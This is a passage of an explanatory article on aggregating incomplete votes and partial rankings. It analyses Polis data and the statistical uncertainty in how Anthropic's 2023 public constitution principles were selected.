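# Aggregating incomplete votes and partial rankings over large pools of candidate AI principles

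## Partial votes, partial rankings and missing answers

Vote aggregation combines many people's ballots into one collective result. Textbook methods assume that every voter has judged every option. That assumption fails when the public writes principles for an AI system, because the pool soon holds hundreds of short statements and each participant answers a few dozen at most. The organisers still want a single list. In 2023, for instance, the AI company Anthropic gathered candidate principles from about a thousand people and, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), reduced them to a "collective constitution" of 75 principles for a language model.

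Votes are recorded in a vote matrix, a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. Each cell holds an agreement, a disagreement, a pass or nothing. A matrix is sparse when most of its cells are empty. For example, *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) cites a Taiwanese consultation on ride-sharing rules in which participants submitted 197 statements and the average person voted on 10.57 of them, about 5%. The consultation ran on Polis, an open-source platform where people write short statements and vote on one another's.

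Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, attributes missing votes to three features of these platforms: participants come and go, so only some are available at any moment; new statements keep arriving; and the pool eventually grows too large for one person to consider. Only the third has to do with patience, since even someone who answers everything on Monday has no vote on a statement that arrives on Tuesday.

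### What a ballot records and what it leaves out

Suppose that five people have complete opinions about five statements:

- A: The AI should refuse to give medical advice.
- B: The AI should say when it is unsure.
- C: The AI should explain the reasons for its answers.
- D: The AI should take no side in party politics.
- E: The AI should always sound cheerful.

The number in each cell is the participant's private ranking (1 is best), and the word is the vote they would cast.

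| | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines | 1, agree | 2, agree | 3, agree | 4, pass | 5, disagree |
| Jonas | 1, agree | 2, agree | 4, disagree | 3, pass | 5, disagree |
| Kofi | 1, agree | 2, agree | 3, agree | 5, disagree | 4, pass |
| Lena | 5, disagree | 1, agree | 2, agree | 3, agree | 4, disagree |
| Mira | 5, disagree | 1, agree | 3, agree | 2, agree | 4, pass |

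A real platform never has this table, only the information its ballot collects. Four kinds of ballot are common, and here is what each would record from Jonas's row.

| Ballot | What Jonas submits | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree/disagree/pass, on A, B and C | agree, agree, disagree | that he prefers A to B; his views on D and E |
| Top-two list | A, then B | the order of C, D and E; where his approval stops |
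| One pairwise comparison, C against D | D | that he agrees with neither; everything about A, B and E |
| Ranking of a small subset: B, C and E | B, C, E | his views on A and D; that he approves only of B |

The first kind of ballot is absolute: it shows whether a person supports a statement, but not how they would prioritize the statements they support. The other three are relative and have the opposite weakness. In *Wiki Surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2015) describe All Our Ideas, a website they built around pairwise comparisons, with an "I can't decide" button for people who will not choose. They note that such data show only which of two items a respondent prefers, not how the respondent feels about either in absolute terms. They also think this helps planners with limited budgets, because respondents cannot simply like everything equally.

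All three relative ballots produce partial rankings. A ranking can be partial because it omits some statements or because it leaves some tied. PrefLib, a public library of preference data, has one file format for orders with ties that cover every option and another for orders with ties that may omit some. An agree/disagree/pass ballot can also be read as a partial ranking that places every agreement above every pass and every pass above every disagreement. PrefLib has a separate format for ballots that sort options into categories.

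A missing statement means different things on different ballots. If Jonas picks A and B, in that order, as his top two of five statements, he puts both above C, D and E, which settles seven of the ten possible pairs. If he ranks B, C and E because the platform showed him only those three, his ballot settles three pairs, and we learn nothing from the absence of A. The difference grows with the size of the pool. A top-five list from 200 statements settles 985 of the 19,900 pairs, while a ranking of five random statements settles 10. But a participant can give an honest top five only after looking at all 200, which nobody will do.

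Even ignoring reading time, the list is not clearly the better ballot. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (Bentert and Skowron, 2019) compared how closely the two formats could reproduce the winner under complete rankings. Random subsets did better in most of the simulations, and the exceptions were populations whose preferences had little or no structure. A plausible reason is that a top list only compares pairs that include one of the voter's favourites, so it doesn't show how voters order the statements in the middle of their ranking.

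### Three reasons for an empty cell

In a vote matrix an empty cell, or missing vote, can come about in three ways.

A vote may be missing because the platform never showed the statement to that person. This is usual on Polis and All Our Ideas, which send different items to different people, and it affects late submissions most. *Closing Commenting Early*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, warns that statements submitted just before a conversation closes may collect only a few votes. It suggests closing submissions halfway through and asking everyone to return.

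An answer may be missing because the participant read the statement, did not care to respond, and moved on or closed the window. A pass, by contrast, is an answer and carries some information about the statement, though it is hard to interpret. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* says frequent passing suggests unclear phrasing or irrelevance, and notes an ongoing dispute over whether people also pass on expert opinions because of the technical language.

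A vote may also be missing because the participant left before reaching the statement. The platform didn't show them the statement in this case either, but only because they left. This difference matters most when everyone scrolls through the same list in the same order, because then only the most patient participants vote on the statements at the bottom, and they may not think like the rest.

Stored data often do not distinguish these cases. Polis codes an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Export*, the cell stays blank if the participant neither voted nor passed. The exported files include a time-stamped history of votes, but the documentation lists no record of which statements each participant saw. An outside analyst therefore cannot tell whether a participant ignored a statement or never saw it. Since Polis displays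 statements one at a time, participants probably ignore few of them, normally just the one on the screen when they leave. Plots can combine even more cases than the files do. In the example on The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* page, yellow stands for both a pass and "did not see".

### When the gaps distort the result

Gaps cost precision in any case, because fewer votes mean noisier estimates. Whether they also push the estimates in one direction depends on why the votes are missing. Statisticians sort the reasons with a scheme due to Donald Rubin. Let M indicate that a cell is empty, X stand for everything the analyst has on record, and Y for the votes that nobody recorded. In the notation of *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records*, the three conditions are:

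- missing completely at random: P(M | X, Y) = P(M)
- missing at random: P(M | X, Y) = P(M | X)
- missing not at random: P(M | X, Y) ≠ P(M | X)

Under the first condition, the empty cells are a random subset of all cells. A platform would come close to this if it drew thirty statements at random for each participant and everyone answered all thirty. A statement's approval rate, the share of its respondents who agreed, is then a fair estimate of the share of all participants who would agree.

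The name of the second condition, "missing at random", misleads people. Votes that are missing at random may differ systematically from the recorded ones, as long as recorded variables explain the whole difference. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) addresses the confusion with an imaginary dialogue between a clinical researcher and a statistician.

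Suppose a platform uses earlier votes to sort people into two opinion groups of 100. In the first group 80% would agree with a statement, and in the second 20% would, so its true support is 50%. The platform shows the statement to 90 people from the first group and 10 from the second, chosen at random within each group. It records 72 + 2 = 74 agreements from 100 votes, so the raw approval rate is 74%. Computing the rate within each group (72 of 90, and 2 of 10) and weighting the groups equally corrects the estimate to 50%, but half of its weight then rests on ten votes.

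Polis's statement routing, the procedure that picks what each person sees next, creates gaps of this second kind. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes a weighted lottery that favours statements that are new to the conversation, likely to reveal where a participant stands, or likely to build consensus. The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* adds that people are less likely to see a statement that others have passed on. All of those weights come from votes already in the matrix, so the routing by itself leaves votes missing at random but not missing completely at random, and methods that treat the two alike can give wrong results.

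Votes are "missing not at random" when people's unrecorded opinions are part of the reason they didn't vote. Suppose 100 people see a statement, and 60 agree and 40 disagree, but half of those who disagree are so irritated by it that they close the page without voting. The vote matrix then contains 60 agreements and 20 disagreements, which gives an approval rate of 75% instead of the true 60%. If nothing in the recorded data distinguishes the 20 who left from those who stayed, reweighting cannot recover the true rate.

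The first two conditions are often called ignorable. *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression* explains that standard modern techniques can handle both, given one further mild assumption, while the third needs an explicit model of how the data went missing, built for each case. "Ignorable" applies to those techniques, not to raw averages, as the 74% above shows. An analyst cannot tell from the matrix whether votes are missing at random. Bhaskaran and Smeeth call the assumption fundamentally untestable, because a test would need the missing values. The analyst has to argue for it from knowledge of the platform and its users, and a log of what appeared on each screen would make that argument much easier.

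Many systems fill the gaps by estimating the missing votes, which Revel and Pénigaud (2025) describe in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* as a common solution to sparsity. Grossi objects on democratic grounds that filling in a vote attributes to a participant an attitude they never expressed, a problem that more accurate estimates would not remove.

### An order, a top set or a representative set

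How much the missing answers matter also depends on what the organisers want from the matrix. A full ranking of 200 statements requires settling the order of 19,900 pairs. These include pairs of unpopular principles, such as those in 140th and 141st place, whose order may take a great many votes to settle and which hardly anyone will use.

Identifying a top set, such as the ten most approved statements, takes far fewer votes. The analyst needs accurate estimates only near the cut-off and can stop collecting votes on a statement once it is clearly in or out of the set.

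A top set can leave people out, however. Halpern and colleagues describe a population in which 51% agree with one batch of statements and 49% with another. A list of the most approved statements contains only the first batch, so it includes nothing that the other 49% agree with. A representative set avoids this by choosing a fixed number of statements so that large like-minded groups each find something they approve. According to Grossi, researchers have defined "representative" in two main ways. One is proportionality, which gives bigger groups more statements, and the other is coverage, which tries to give as many participants as possible at least one statement they support.

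The representative set also requires data on how the same people voted on different statements. If two statements each have 50% approval, they may appeal to the same half of the participants or to opposite halves, in which case the pair serves everyone. Only votes from people who voted on both statements can distinguish these cases, and a sparse matrix contains very few such people. If 1,000 participants each vote on 10 statements drawn at random from 197, each statement receives about 51 votes, but a typical pair of statements has only two or three voters in common.

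### Approval, Borda and pairwise majority on complete ballots

Three ways of counting recur in work on this problem. All three are simple when no answers are missing, so the five complete rows above are enough to introduce them.

Approval ranks by number of agreements, which gives the order B (five), C (four), A (three), D (two), E (none).

The Borda count scores statements by their positions on each ballot. With m statements, a ballot gives m − p points to the statement in position p, so here first place earns four points and last place earns none. B receives 17 points, A 12, C 10, D 8 and E 3, so the order is B, A, C, D, E.

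Pairwise majority compares statements two at a time, and the one more people prefer wins. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, because Ines, Jonas and Kofi all put it first. B beats C, D and E unanimously, C beats D by three to two and E by five to none, and D beats E by four to one. The order is therefore A, B, C, D, E. A statement that beats every other is a Condorcet winner, and many theorists hold that a good rule must elect one whenever it exists. There isn't always a Condorcet winner. If three voters rank three statements as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the majorities form a cycle.

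The same five people's complete votes put the medical-advice rule (A) first, second or third, depending on the counting method. Pairwise majority rewards A for its three first places, regardless of how strongly Lena and Mira reject it. Borda penalises A for its two last places. Approval counts only whether each person supports A, and two of the five do not. The methods differ on what a collective preference is, so more data would not settle the disagreement.

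Borda and pairwise majority are more closely related than the results suggest. A statement's Borda score is the number of pairwise preferences in its favour, counted across all ballots. B is ahead of A on two ballots and ahead of C, D and E on five each, so its score is 2 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 17. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) notes that one can therefore find the Borda winner from pairwise margins alone, without a complete ranking from any voter.

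When ballots are incomplete, each rule also needs a convention for how to treat the gaps. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), a study of ranked-choice elections, uses a Borda count in which a voter who ranks only candidate A in a four-candidate race gives A three points and the other three zero, as if they had all been ranked last. This may be tolerable when the voter saw every name and chose to rank only one. On a platform that chooses which statements each person sees, the same convention would penalise statements for not being shown.

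## What 119 Polis conversations show about sparse votes

Polis fills in missing votes with averages when it sorts participants into opinion groups, and ignores them when it scores statements, so it does not treat an unseen statement as if everyone had ranked it last. How well either step works depends on which votes people cast, which depends on which statements Polis showed them and how long they stayed.

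Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined this across many conversations at once and found no earlier study that had done so. Polis has no public index, so he searched the web for published vote files and found 271 distinct conversations. He excluded 94 with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without one clear voting period, and eight with other problems. The remaining 119 contain 6.88 million votes. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements. The largest, held by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen in 2018, had more than 33,000 participants. The organisers all chose to publish their data, and one Slovak operator accounts for 22 of the 119 conversations, so the percentages may not hold for Polis use in general.

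### The lottery that picks the next statement

Polis's lottery draws from the statements that the participant has not yet answered. A statement's chance is proportional to its priority weight. Small and colleagues published the formula in 2021, and Gelauff found the same one in the source code. For a statement with S votes so far, of which A are agreements and P are passes:

- smoothed agreement rate: a = (A + 1) / (S + 2)
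- smoothed pass rate: p = (P + 1) / (S + 2)
- priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

E, the extremity, measures how strongly the statement separates people on Polis's map of opinions. The last factor is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen. Setting E to zero shows how the votes alone affect the weight.

| Votes so far | Priority weight |
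| --- | --- |
| none | 5.06 |
| 3 passes | 0.06 |
| 20 agreements | 1.87 |
| 10 agreements, 10 disagreements | 0.51 |
| 10 agreements, 10 passes | 0.14 |
| 20 disagreements | 0.004 |

A new statement is about ten times as likely to be shown next as an evenly divided one with twenty votes. The formula also favours agreement. Gelauff calculates that, at equal extremity, a statement with ten agreements gets 121 times the weight of one with ten disagreements, and that the ratio rises to 961 at thirty votes. A principle that nearly everyone rejects therefore soon stops getting votes, which saves participants' time if the first voters were typical.

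If a statement's first votes are unrepresentative, the error can last. Three passes in a row cut a new statement's weight from 5.06 to 0.06, and it may then wait a long time for the votes that would correct the error. A statement that happens to start with three agreements stays in circulation, so later votes bring its approval rate back to a realistic level. Raw approval rates will therefore tend to be too low for statements that dropped out of circulation early.

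At any given moment, each statement has the same weight for every participant, so Polis does not, for example, send a statement mainly to one opinion group. But someone who casts five votes will mostly see high-weight statements, while someone who casts 150 also sees the rest, so votes on low-weight statements come disproportionately from people who cast many votes.

According to Gelauff, Polis gave every statement the same weight until January 2018, and a bug caused it to do so again from March 2025 to July 2026. The 2015 Taiwanese ride-sharing consultation predates the weighted lottery, but its matrix was also sparse.

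### From a sparse matrix to opinion groups

Small and colleagues describe how Polis keeps recalculating its opinion groups while voting continues. It first drops participants with fewer than seven votes, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. It then replaces each missing vote with the average of the recorded votes on that statement. If 60 people agreed with a statement (1), 20 disagreed (−1) and 20 passed (0), everyone who did not vote on it gets 0.4.

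Polis then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the rows of a table differ most. It keeps the top two, so each participant becomes a point on a two-dimensional map. The analysis measures each vote against the statement's average, so a cell that holds the average adds nothing. People with few votes therefore land near the centre, whatever they think. To compensate, Polis moves each point outward by a factor of √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number the participant answered. In a conversation with 128 statements, the factor is 2 for someone who answered 32 and 4 for someone who answered 8.

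This correction can spread people out, but it adds no information about them. The position of the person with eight votes is still based on only those votes, and multiplying it by four also multiplies the noise. Small and colleagues add that the factor may be too large early on, because the routing tends to send the most informative statements first. They also report a bug that counted rejected statements as answered, which weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations. Using averages is the crudest way to fill the cells, since it ignores everything else the participant said.

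Finally, Polis groups nearby points with k-means clustering, which places K centres on the map, assigns each point to the nearest one, and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing. It tries two to five groups and prefers the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer participants are to their own group than to the others. Because it never tries a single group, Polis splits even a population with no real division into at least two.

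The seven-vote threshold discards many participants, and the flat map discards much of the variation in votes. In Gelauff's data, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and few came back. Nearly 2,000 people took part in the ride-sharing consultation, and 1,238 remained after Small and colleagues removed the rejected statements and the participants with too few votes. The two directions of the map captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation in their votes. The first separated supporters of Uber from opponents well, but the map was unlikely to show a finer disagreement.

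### What an unseen statement scores

Once it has groups, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with each statement:

P(group, statement) = (agreements in the group + 1) / (votes in the group + 2)

The group-aware consensus score is the product of these estimates over all groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate to 1/2 when nobody in a group has voted and prevent division by zero. Multiplying the estimates lets even a small group block a statement if its members unite against it.

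Passes count as votes in this formula. The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments* defines the denominator as everyone in the group who votes on the statement, and it lists passing as a possible vote. A pass therefore lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, while a missing vote has no effect. Suppose six members of a group agree with a statement and four are unsure what it means. If those four pass, the group's estimate is 7/12, or 0.58. If they leave without voting on it, the estimate is 7/8, or 0.88.

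The table shows the consensus score when every group votes in the same way.

| Votes in each group | Score with two groups | Score with five groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 1 agreement | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 8 agreements out of 10 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 80 agreements out of 100 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

A statement that nobody has seen gets 1/2 from each group, and these multiply to 0.25 with two groups and about 0.03 with five. It ranks level with a statement that splits every group evenly, and above one that hundreds of people have seen and mostly rejected. For Polis data, 1/2 is a rather low guess, because 81.7% of the 21,432 statements in Gelauff's collection with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. A good principle submitted on the last day will therefore probably rank lower than it should.

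Having few votes from one group can matter as much as having few votes overall. Suppose 80 of 100 voters in one group agree with a statement, but only two people in the other group have voted on it. The score is 0.60 if both agree and 0.20 if both disagree. The statement's rank then depends mostly on those two people, and the score comes without a margin of error that would show this.

Small and colleagues consider Polis weaker on questions that ask people to rank or prioritise, and All Our Ideas better for producing a definitive order. A high consensus score means that all groups tend to agree with a principle, but it doesn't measure how important they think the principle is.

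### How much of the pool people answer

The median participant in Gelauff's collection cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, but at least a tenth of participants cast no more than one vote, and the most active tenth cast 136 or more. Only 8.5% came back after a break of an hour or longer, although Polis recognises people by browser cookies, so some returning participants may count as new ones.

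*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread in 18 open Polis datasets. Often up to a third of the voters in a conversation responded to only one statement, frequently one they had written themselves, while a few people voted on hundreds. Polis creates some of these one-vote rows automatically, because it presumes that participants support the statements they submit and records an agreement for them. Someone who submits a statement and leaves without voting therefore appears in the matrix as a voter with one agreement.

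Gelauff checked this presumption by predicting authors' opinions of their own statements from their other votes and from how other participants' votes on the statements correlated. He had enough data for 6,980 statements and predicted that authors would disagree with 18.5% of them. Some of these predictions will be wrong, because the method is not very precise. The predicted support for authors' own statements was only slightly higher than for the next statement they voted on. People may also submit a view they do not hold to see how others react. Either way, anyone reanalysing Polis data would do well to remove these automatic votes, which matter most for statements with few other votes.

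On average, voters in the 18 datasets answered 18.2% of the statements. Of those responses, 56.3% were agreements, 27.3% disagreements and 16.4% passes. Lindeboom and colleagues needed complete ballots to test their methods for choosing a set of statements, so they counted every pass and every missing vote as disapproval. After they also removed the statements that more than half of the voters had approved, approvals made up 8.9% of the vote matrix. They chose this convention as a worst case, and it works for that purpose. But it would badly misrepresent public opinion, because it turns statements that most respondents liked into statements that almost everyone rejects.

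Some conversations come much closer to a full matrix. Gelauff calls a conversation "exhaustible" if participants tended to vote on most of the statements available to them, and "open-ended" if they did not.

| | Exhaustible | Open-ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 48 | 64 |
| Statements in the median conversation | 85 | 208 |
| Share of available statements that the median participant answered | 93% | 15% |
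| Median number of votes in the first session | 33 | 27 |
| Median length of the first session | 226 seconds | 226 seconds |

The shares are estimates because the files do not record which statements were available when each person arrived. Gelauff treats a statement as available once someone other than its author has voted on it. For 4% of the participants in exhaustible conversations, this gives fewer available statements than the number of votes they cast.

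People with a smaller stack of statements cast more votes in the same time. Gelauff suggests that they may keep going when they can see the end, which is plausible because the Polis screen shows how many statements remain. But the evidence is weak. The gap between 93% and 15% results largely from how he defined the two kinds of conversation. The six extra votes could also reflect reverse causation, because keen participants are more likely to finish a stack and so make their conversation count as exhaustible. Across all the conversations, a 10% larger pool was associated with about 2% more votes per person, which doesn't fit a simple rule that fewer statements bring more votes. Nobody assigned stack sizes at random, and Gelauff presents the effect as a hypothesis for future trials.

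For a pool of 200 principles, it would matter little whether people cast 27 votes or 33, since either number covers at most a sixth of the pool. An organiser who wants a nearly full matrix has to cut the pool, and then moderators decide which statements the public gets to judge. In the 112 conversations that Gelauff classified, participants submitted about 37,000 statements, and only about 45% received a vote from another participant. A few large conversations account for most of the rest, since in the median conversation nearly nine in ten statements got at least one such vote.

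Gelauff compared 1,212 statements that moderators rejected after they had collected at least ten votes with other statements from the same conversations that had as many votes. Agreement with the rejected statements was 9.3 percentage points lower, mostly because more people had passed on them, and disagreement was not significantly higher. This suggests that moderators mainly removed unclear or irrelevant statements. But the comparison leaves out statements that moderators rejected before anyone could vote, where bias would be hardest to detect.

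### Groups that outsiders cannot recompute

The consensus score depends on the opinion groups, which an outsider cannot reproduce from the published votes. Each time Polis recalculates, it starts from the previous result, carrying over the directions of the map, the centres of the groups and the number of groups, so the final groups depend on the order in which votes arrived as well as on the votes themselves. Starting from the previous result makes the calculation faster. Small and colleagues also explain that Polis changes the number of groups only after the new number has come out best at least four times in a row, so that the display does not keep jumping.

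The published files contain only the final state, without the intermediate states or the times at which Polis calculated them, and Gelauff could not meaningfully recover the reported groups. The files in his collection also include 180,944 votes on statements that moderators later rejected. Polis blanks out these votes before clustering.

To see how much the history matters, Gelauff recalculated the groups in 112 conversations from their final votes, using Polis's own range of group numbers but not the carried-over state. This gave the same number of groups as Polis had reported in 70 conversations, more in 33, and fewer in nine. Random starting points don't explain the differences, because repeated runs with different ones gave identical groupings in 97.8% of cases. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated numbers are better.

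Changing the number of groups can reverse the order of two statements even if no votes change. Suppose there are two groups with many voters. Statement X has 90% agreement in one and 60% in the other, and statement Y has 72% in both. X leads with a score of 0.54 to Y's 0.52. Now suppose Polis splits the second group into equal halves, with 90% agreement on X in one half and 30% in the other, while Y still has 72% everywhere. X drops to 0.24 and Y to 0.37, so Y leads. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. The split version is arguably more informative because it reveals a minority that rejects X, but the organisers can't choose which version Polis uses.

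Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis after voting closes. They could then choose a clustering method openly, apply it to all the final votes and check whether the top statements remain at the top when the number of groups changes.

### Which missing-data condition fails

Votes in Polis data are not missing completely at random because the lottery is weighted. This would be true even with equal weights, because early visitors can't vote on statements added later, moderators withdraw some statements partway through, and people leave at different points.

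It is harder to judge whether the votes are missing at random. If the lottery were the only reason for the gaps, they could be, and an analyst could even correct for the gaps by reweighting, because any statement the moderators let in may come up for any participant, according to The Computational Democracy Project. But the analyst would have to know everything that went into the weights. An outsider can only estimate past weights from the time-stamped votes, because Polis did not save the maps that the extremity values came from, and the files do not record when moderators accepted or rejected a statement.

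Departures are a bigger obstacle, because even a full record of the lottery would not show whether people left because of the statement on the screen. Gelauff found that people take about 10% longer to vote when they disagree with the majority than when they agree, for statements of similar length and controversy. The extra effort might drive some dissenters away, but the timings cover only votes that people cast, so they cannot show why others left. Lindeboom and colleagues also doubt that the partial ballots represent full ones, so they declined to extrapolate from them.

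The files don't record what participants thought of the statements they skipped, so nobody can calculate from them how often Polis puts two principles in the wrong order or a participant in the wrong group. The mismatch in 42 of the 112 recomputed conversations is between two estimates, and either could be wrong. The exhaustible conversations come closest to a complete matrix, and about a third of their participants answered every statement available to them. Those participants may be unusually patient, though, and they voted only on statements that moderators had let through.

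Gelauff proposes using the routing bug as a natural experiment. Comparing the months with equal weights to other periods could show more directly how much the usual weights distort approval rates. Someone would first have to establish which conversations ran on the faulty version, which may be hard because many organisers host their own copy of Polis.

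## The 2023 public constitution as a record of sparse voting

Anthropic was among the organisations that ran a modified copy of Polis. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with public input into AI, to let Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise, which the researchers believe produced the first language model trained on principles supplied by the public. They also released their code and the anonymised votes, so this is an unusually well-documented case of a sparse vote matrix that became rules for an AI system.

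### Who voted, and how much

The organisers recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, aiming for a representative mix of age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted off-topic submissions. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But that is a lower bar than reading and talking about generative AI, so the sample probably over-represents people who follow AI.

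Voting began with 21 seed statements that the organisers had written as examples. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all the available ones if there were fewer, before they could add their own. According to the instructions, they could finish after 40. These rules probably made the number of votes per participant more even than in open Polis conversations, where at least a tenth of participants cast no more than one vote. They also make participants less likely to leave because of a statement they dislike, and such departures would bias the approval rates. But a quota may encourage people to click carelessly until they reach it.

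The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 38.2 votes per person. Huang and colleagues and Anthropic's October 2023 blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI*, both give an average of 34 votes per person. That figure may be the number of votes per submitted statement, since 38,252 divided by 1,127 is 33.9.

The group sizes don't match the sample either. Polis found two opinion groups, which Huang and colleagues show with 708 and 386 members, 1,094 people in total. Anthropic explains in its caption to the same figure that these are raw data, from before the organisers removed invalid participants and statements. It is unclear whether the 38,252 votes include those cast by the removed participants.

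### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements on its own, using criteria set in advance. It removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant, or too badly phrased to understand. It also removed requests that this kind of training could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". It rewrote statements instead of deleting them where it could. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of those submitted.

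The organisers then ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus, which for two groups is the product of their estimated agreement rates. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. Two researchers independently split the statements into separate ideas and settled their differences by discussion. The team took statements from the top of the ranking until it had 95 different ideas, which put the cut-off score at 0.723.

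The votes determined the order of the statements, but the cutoff of 95 came from the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written for Claude, its language model, which contained 95 distinct ideas in 58 principles. The team trained with Constitutional AI, a method in which a grader model judges which of two responses better fits a written principle. The team had not adapted the method for this project, and it expected training to go more smoothly if the public's constitution was about as long and dense as the existing one. Matching the two also made the resulting models easier to compare. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no "true" reference point for the threshold existed.

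Finally, three researchers merged similar statements, and the team reworded the results as instructions to the grader. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the resulting 75 principles. Roughly half of their concepts also appear in the company's own principles.

| Stage | Number left | Who or what decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted | 1,127 | participants |
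| Passed moderation | 275 | the Collective Intelligence Project |
| Above the cut-off | about 110 | votes, with the length set by Anthropic's constitution |
| Final principles | 75 | three researchers who merged similar statements |

The figure of 110 is an estimate. Huang and colleagues list about 71 statements that they treated as similar, and these became 34 principles. If each of the other 41 principles came from a single statement, about 112 statements passed the cut-off. That is about 40% of the pool, which fits a cut-off slightly above the median. Moderation therefore removed about 850 statements, and the votes removed about 165.

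The rule for adopting principles was stricter than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests when it describes the process as a kind of rule by the majority, with principles that most participants chose governing everyone. Since neither agreement rate can exceed 1, a statement could reach 0.723 only if at least 72.3% of voters in each group agreed with it. If everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agreed, overall support would be about 89%, and the statement would still fail. The process did resemble majority rule in that the smaller group could not get a principle adopted without the larger group's support.

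The seed statements show what such a rule tends to select. At least nine of the 21 appear in the final constitution, alone or merged with others. They include seeds against threats, torture and discrimination. The seeds on free speech, marginalised communities, non-Western perspectives and support for democracy do not appear. Two opposed seeds are also absent, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues cite that pair as an example of statements that failed for lack of consensus between the groups.

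### How uncertain the cut-off was

The 38,252 votes average at most 139 for each of the 275 statements. The true average may be lower because the total may include votes on statements that moderators later rejected, or votes from participants whom the organisers later removed. If each statement's votes were divided in the same proportion as the raw groups, an average of 139 would mean about 90 votes from one group and 49 from the other.

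Suppose that 85% of the voters in each group agreed with a statement. Its score is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, almost exactly the cut-off. Writing p for each group's agreement rate and n for its number of votes, the sampling error is approximately:

- variance = p₂² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₁² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂
- with these figures: 0.7225 × 0.1275 × (1/90 + 1/49) = 0.0029
- standard error = √0.0029 = 0.054

A 95% interval for this statement runs from about 0.62 to 0.83. The smaller group accounts for about two-thirds of the variance because it cast only 49 of the votes. Statements added late will often have received fewer votes than early ones.

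| Votes on the statement | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.53 to 0.92 |
| 139 | 0.05 | 0.62 to 0.83 |
| 400 | 0.03 | 0.66 to 0.78 |

The median statement scored 0.023 below the cut-off, less than half a standard error at 139 votes. A statement with a true score of 0.70 would have about a one-in-three chance of scoring above the 0.723 cut-off, and one with a true score of 0.75 would have about a 30% chance of scoring below it.

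The published figures also allow a rough guess at how many statements this affected. If about 110 of the 275 scored above the cut-off of 0.723 and half scored above 0.70, then 25 to 30 scored between the two. The 110 that passed had scores between 0.723 and 0.96, so if these were evenly spaced, about 23 were within 0.05 of the cut-off. That puts about fifty statements, nearly a fifth of the pool, within one standard error of the cut-off, plus any that scored between 0.67 and 0.70. Adding up each statement's chance of landing on the wrong side suggests that ten or more got in by luck and a similar number missed out. Both numbers would be higher if scores were bunched near the cut-off, as the 25 to 30 just below it suggest.

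Results at the two ends of the ranking are much more reliable. A statement with 98% agreement in both groups scores 0.96 with a standard error of about 0.02, so it would pass in almost any repeat of the exercise. The organisers list "AI should be an ordained minister" among the statements with low overall agreement, and it is unlikely to have failed by chance.

All these margins probably understate the uncertainty, because they treat the votes on a statement as a random sample from two fixed groups. The groups came from the same sparse votes, and Polis's lottery favours some statements over others. Huang and colleagues report the scores without margins of error and suggest sensitivity analyses as future work. With the released data, someone could replace the average of 139 with each statement's actual count. They could also redraw the participants at random many times, regroup them each time,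 and record how often each statement is selected.

Errors near the cut-off have little effect on the list's overall popularity, because a statement with a true score of 0.70 has nearly as much support as one with 0.74. Many of the submitted ideas also came in several versions. The list of similar statements contains a dozen about facts and honesty, so that theme would have survived the loss of any one of them. But an idea expressed in only one statement would have been lost if that statement were wrongly excluded.

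The selection method made these errors matter more than necessary. The team did not weight the principles, so one that barely passed counted as much in training as the most popular one, while one that barely failed was left out. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and using each one in training more or less often according to its score. Statements at 0.70 and 0.74 would then have had almost equal influence, and an error of 0.05 would have made little difference. But the document would have been longer, and the team worried that a longer one might not train well. They would also have had to decide how much influence to give statements that most people rejected.

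### Principles that nobody voted on in their final form

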